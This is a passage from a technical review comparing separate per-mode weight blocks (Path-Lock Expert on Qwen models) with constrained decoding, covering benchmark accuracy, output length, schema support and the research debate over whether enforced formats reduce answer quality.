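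| Test | Accuracy, shared (%) | Accuracy, separate (%) | Tokens, shared | Tokens, separate | "Wait" and similar words per answer, shared | Same, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 35.3 | 44.7 | 8,665 | 4,101 | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 1,040 | 702 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPQA | 46.0 | 45.9 | 2,514 | 736 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7 | 86.6 | 264 | 180 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

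Answers became shorter on all four tests, and the words typical of thinking mode nearly disappeared. Accuracy rose only on AIME24. The percentages for that test fit five attempts at each of the 30 problems, which would mean 67 correct answers instead of 53, so part of the gain could be chance. In thinking mode, both models were about equally accurate on AIME24 (60.0 per cent with shared blocks and 61.3 with separate ones).

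A further test compared the two-block design with fully separate models. Wang and colleagues took the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had no instruction training, and trained one copy only on direct answers and another only on thinking examples. On MATH500, the direct-answer model averaged 358 tokens and got 64.3 per cent right, while the no-think mode of a two-block model averaged 368 tokens and got 64.5 per cent right. The two-block model's thinking mode also scored about the same as the thinking-only model. Very little of the thinking behaviour therefore seems to have leaked through the shared attention in this test. However, Wang and colleagues did not train a version with shared blocks from the same base model, so the test doesn't show how much of the separation depends on having two blocks.

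### Results that complicate the picture

On GPQA, the two-block version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer no-think answers than the shared version (3,857 tokens against 2,910), while the original model used only 775. All three got about 30 per cent right, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The two-block answers contained no words like "wait", so a developer who measured leakage only by counting such words would have detected none.

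The other Qwen2.5-7B results are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues' main table seems to combine two different models. They report that separate blocks raised no-think accuracy on AIME24 from 3.3 to 26.0 per cent. But the output lengths they give for the two-block model on AIME24 and MATH500 match those of a version trained on an easier dataset, while its GPQA results match a version trained on the harder one.

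The choice of data mattered more than the number of blocks. The two-block Qwen3-4B had a no-think accuracy of 14.0 per cent on AIME24 when trained on the easier dataset, instead of 44.7. This 31-point gap is over three times the gain from separating the blocks.

The results also depend on the starting model. Wang and colleagues repeated the training from the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which already had both modes. Its no-think answers on AIME24 were no shorter than before training, although accuracy rose from 20.7 to 40.0 per cent. In thinking mode, the average answer grew from 11,600 to 31,700 tokens with no gain in accuracy. The long reasoning examples in the training data may have caused this growth, but there was no shared-block model for comparison. Whatever the cause, a user would have to pay for the extra tokens.

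Of the three starting models, those that had originally reasoned more retained more leakage. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning habits persist in the shared attention. These habits could equally persist in the no-think blocks, which began as copies of the original model's blocks.

Storing a second set of blocks takes the total to about 1.67 times the size of the original model, compared with 2 times for two complete models. The computation per token doesn't increase, because only one block in each layer runs. A LoRA adapter for each mode would need far less memory. Wang and colleagues think adapters may be too small to separate the modes fully, but they did not test any.

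### What stays shared

Separate blocks remove only part of the spillover described in the previous section. In the formula for a small training step, the sum over parameters now covers only the third of the model that both modes share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each mode can still affect the other through these shared parameters.

That third includes the attention heads, a few of which are mainly responsible for keeping the ordinary Qwen3 models in no-think mode. In Path-Lock Expert, software chooses the block, so the choice doesn't depend on those heads. But the control token is still in the prompt, and the heads can still attend to it. Reinforcement learning in no-think mode could therefore still change how the model responds to the token, though this is an inference, since the experiments used only ordinary fine-tuning.

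### Constrained decoding

The other approach leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can write. In constrained decoding, software checks before each token which continuations could still lead to a valid output, and sets the probability of all others to zero. A developer defines "valid" with a grammar, a set of rules for building strings, or with a JSON schema. JSON is a common text format for data, and a schema lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold.

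Suppose an app needs the number of times a singer won Album of the Year, in the form `{"awards": 2}`. The schema requires a whole number. After the model has written `{"awards":`, its probabilities for the next token might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
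| several | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.40. The software divides each of their probabilities by Z so that they add up to 1 again. In general, for an allowed token t after the text so far,

q(t) = p(t) / Z.

The app will now always receive a number, but the number will be wrong one time in four. Masking guarantees that the output has the right form, but not that it is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a wrong answer in a valid schema as the worrying case for models under 3 billion parameters.

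The guarantee also covers only the property the rules describe. Similarly, Qwen3's empty reasoning block doesn't stop the model from reasoning in its answer.

Developers usually turn the feature on in the request. In the interface of .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, they pass the schema as `response_format`.

### How firm is the guarantee of form?

The software has to support every rule in the schema, and in early 2025 it often did not. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six constrained decoding systems. The best supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial services from OpenAI and Google generally supported the fewest, but when they accepted a schema, their output almost always complied with it. Developers can deal with a rejected schema much more easily than with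 output that silently breaks a rule.

Even with masking, an output is invalid if it reaches the length limit before closing every bracket or tag. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with four formats, and masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Some of the remaining failures were probably answers cut off in this way.

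The speed of constrained decoding depends heavily on the software. For schemas that describe function calls, Geng and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with two of the systems, and 6 with a third, Guidance. Where the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field's name, Guidance inserts it without running the model for each token. The benchmark comes from the Guidance project, so its choice of tests may suit that system. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), by contrast, answers to school mathematics problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constraints as without.

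### Does a required format make answers worse?

An output format should change only how an answer looks, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether enforcing a format through constrained decoding also makes answers less accurate.

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several ways of obtaining JSON and other formats. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks but raised them on some classification tasks, perhaps by restricting the possible answers.

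On a task that requires joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in JSON mode because it always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, and so answered before doing any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school mathematics problems fell from 87.0 per cent when the prompt asked for JSON to 23.4 per cent when it also specified a schema, probably because of formatting errors. In the same study, 60 per cent of its JSON answers on this test couldn't be parsed.

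Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by .txt, objected that the prompts were not comparable. One of the prompts for structured answers told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and repeated three tests with Llama 3 8B. Structured answers then scored slightly higher on all three, including 77 against 73 per cent on the last-letter task. With 150 questions, that gap is about six answers, so it is better evidence against a large loss than for a gain. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* noted that Kurt had tested only one model, and extended the comparison to GPT-4o-mini.

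Tam and colleagues' own results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that masking was not the main problem. On the school mathematics problems, the model scored 94.6 per cent in free text, 87.2 when the prompt asked for a format, and 91.7 when software enforced a schema. On the other two reasoning tasks, it also did slightly better with the enforced schema than with the request alone.

### Separating the request from the mask

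Lee and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the prompt the same and turning the mask on or off. Averaged over the six open models and three reasoning tests, accuracy was 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 per cent with a request for a format, and 55.7 per cent with the same kind of request and a mask. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by about four points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another one or two. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format in which accuracy changed significantly, 36 showed a significant change even without the mask.

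The request itself therefore affects the quality of the answer as well as its format. This effect is probably due partly to length, because 71 per cent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when their length changed greatly. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, also lowered a judge's ratings of writing, even when the researchers removed the markup first.

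Newer commercial models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, and often gained some. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with remarks about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. Its JSON answers were unaffected, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered only JSON. The older GPT-5 nano got 86.7 per cent right with the same XML prompt and mask.

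### Can masking itself change the answer?

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, attribute more of the problem to the mask. They measure how much the mask changes the model's probabilities at each step as log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allows. If the model was about to write "The answer is" and gave the only allowed token, an opening bracket, a probability of 0.01, forcing the bracket adds 4.6. The model then continues from an opening it would rarely have written.

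In their example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and may output only a JSON field with the answer. It writes 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. When it first writes an unrestricted draft and then fills in the JSON, it gives the correct answer, 14. Drafting first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. However, the schema left no room for reasoning, so the draft gave the model space to reason as well as reducing the distortion. Part of the log(1/Z) total also comes from the change of format that the developer wanted, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

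Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach the opposite conclusion with a short proof. Take a correct output y* that the rules allow, and keep the prompt and any earlier reasoning the same. Masking changes its probability to

q(y*) = p(y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ).

Every Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct output can't fall. In the awards example, it rises from 0.30 to 0.75.

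This is compatible with the results of Reddy and colleagues, because the proof treats a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. Suppose a model solves an equation correctly in free text 90 per cent of the time and answers in JSON the other 10 per cent, where only half its answers are right. Under a strict measure, which counts only correct answers in JSON, masking raises the score from 5 to 50 per cent. Under a lenient measure, which counts any correct answer, masking lowers it from 95 to 50 per cent. The strict measure is right for an app that can't read free text, but testing whether the format makes the model reason less well requires the lenient one.

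The proof also doesn't apply when the mask restricts the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues say the effect is then unpredictable. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) tested a model that had to review its own work in a fixed structure, and accuracy fell from 50 to 38 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Rules about content can help when the developer knows something about the answer. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues allowed only answers with exactly four letters. Together with the format rules, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 per cent for the same reasoning. A wrong rule would lower accuracy. For example, if the awards schema allowed only numbers above 2, the model could never be right.

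The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason before imposing a format. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then put the answer into the required format in a second step. Compared with a single formatted answer, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Turning on thinking mode improved it in 43 but lowered it in 11. The second formatting step roughly doubles the number of tokens. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate call by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the mask applies.

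Even then, a developer has to check the values as well as the format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores both for this reason.

### The two approaches on the four tests

Both approaches make a setting's *effect* more certain. Path-Lock Expert guarantees which weights run, but what those weights do still depends on training, as the long GPQA answers show. Constrained decoding acts on the output directly, so it comes much closer to *sufficiency* for any property that software can check token by token, such as whether the answer is a whole number or contains a banned word. It can't require a direct answer in the sense that matters for thinking modes, because no grammar separates necessary working from unnecessary deliberation. The nearest substitute is a hard limit on length, which may cut an answer off.

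On *selectivity*, separate blocks protect one mode from much of what the other learns, but the modes share the remaining weights, and the ordinary Qwen3-4B's output in thinking mode became far longer after training. Constrained decoding changes no parameters, so it can't permanently alter other settings. It affects only the answer being generated, with side effects that range from negligible to the collapse of GPT-5.4 nano's XML answers.

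They differ most on composition. Path-Lock Expert has one switch with two positions. If a developer added a second two-way switch and gave each of the four combinations its own blocks, the model would grow to about three times its original size. A combination missing from the training data would have blocks never trained for it, so this design would handle unseen combinations worse than a shared model might. Using separate parts for each switch would avoid that problem, but the parts would then have to work together.

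Decoding rules are easier to combine, at least in principle. The software can allow only continuations that satisfy two sets of rules at once, without any training examples of the pair. If no output can satisfy both, as with a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to include "telephone", the software can report the conflict before the model writes anything. This works only for rules that the software supports, which leaves out a summary's accuracy, a letter's tone and most other things people ask for in a prompt.
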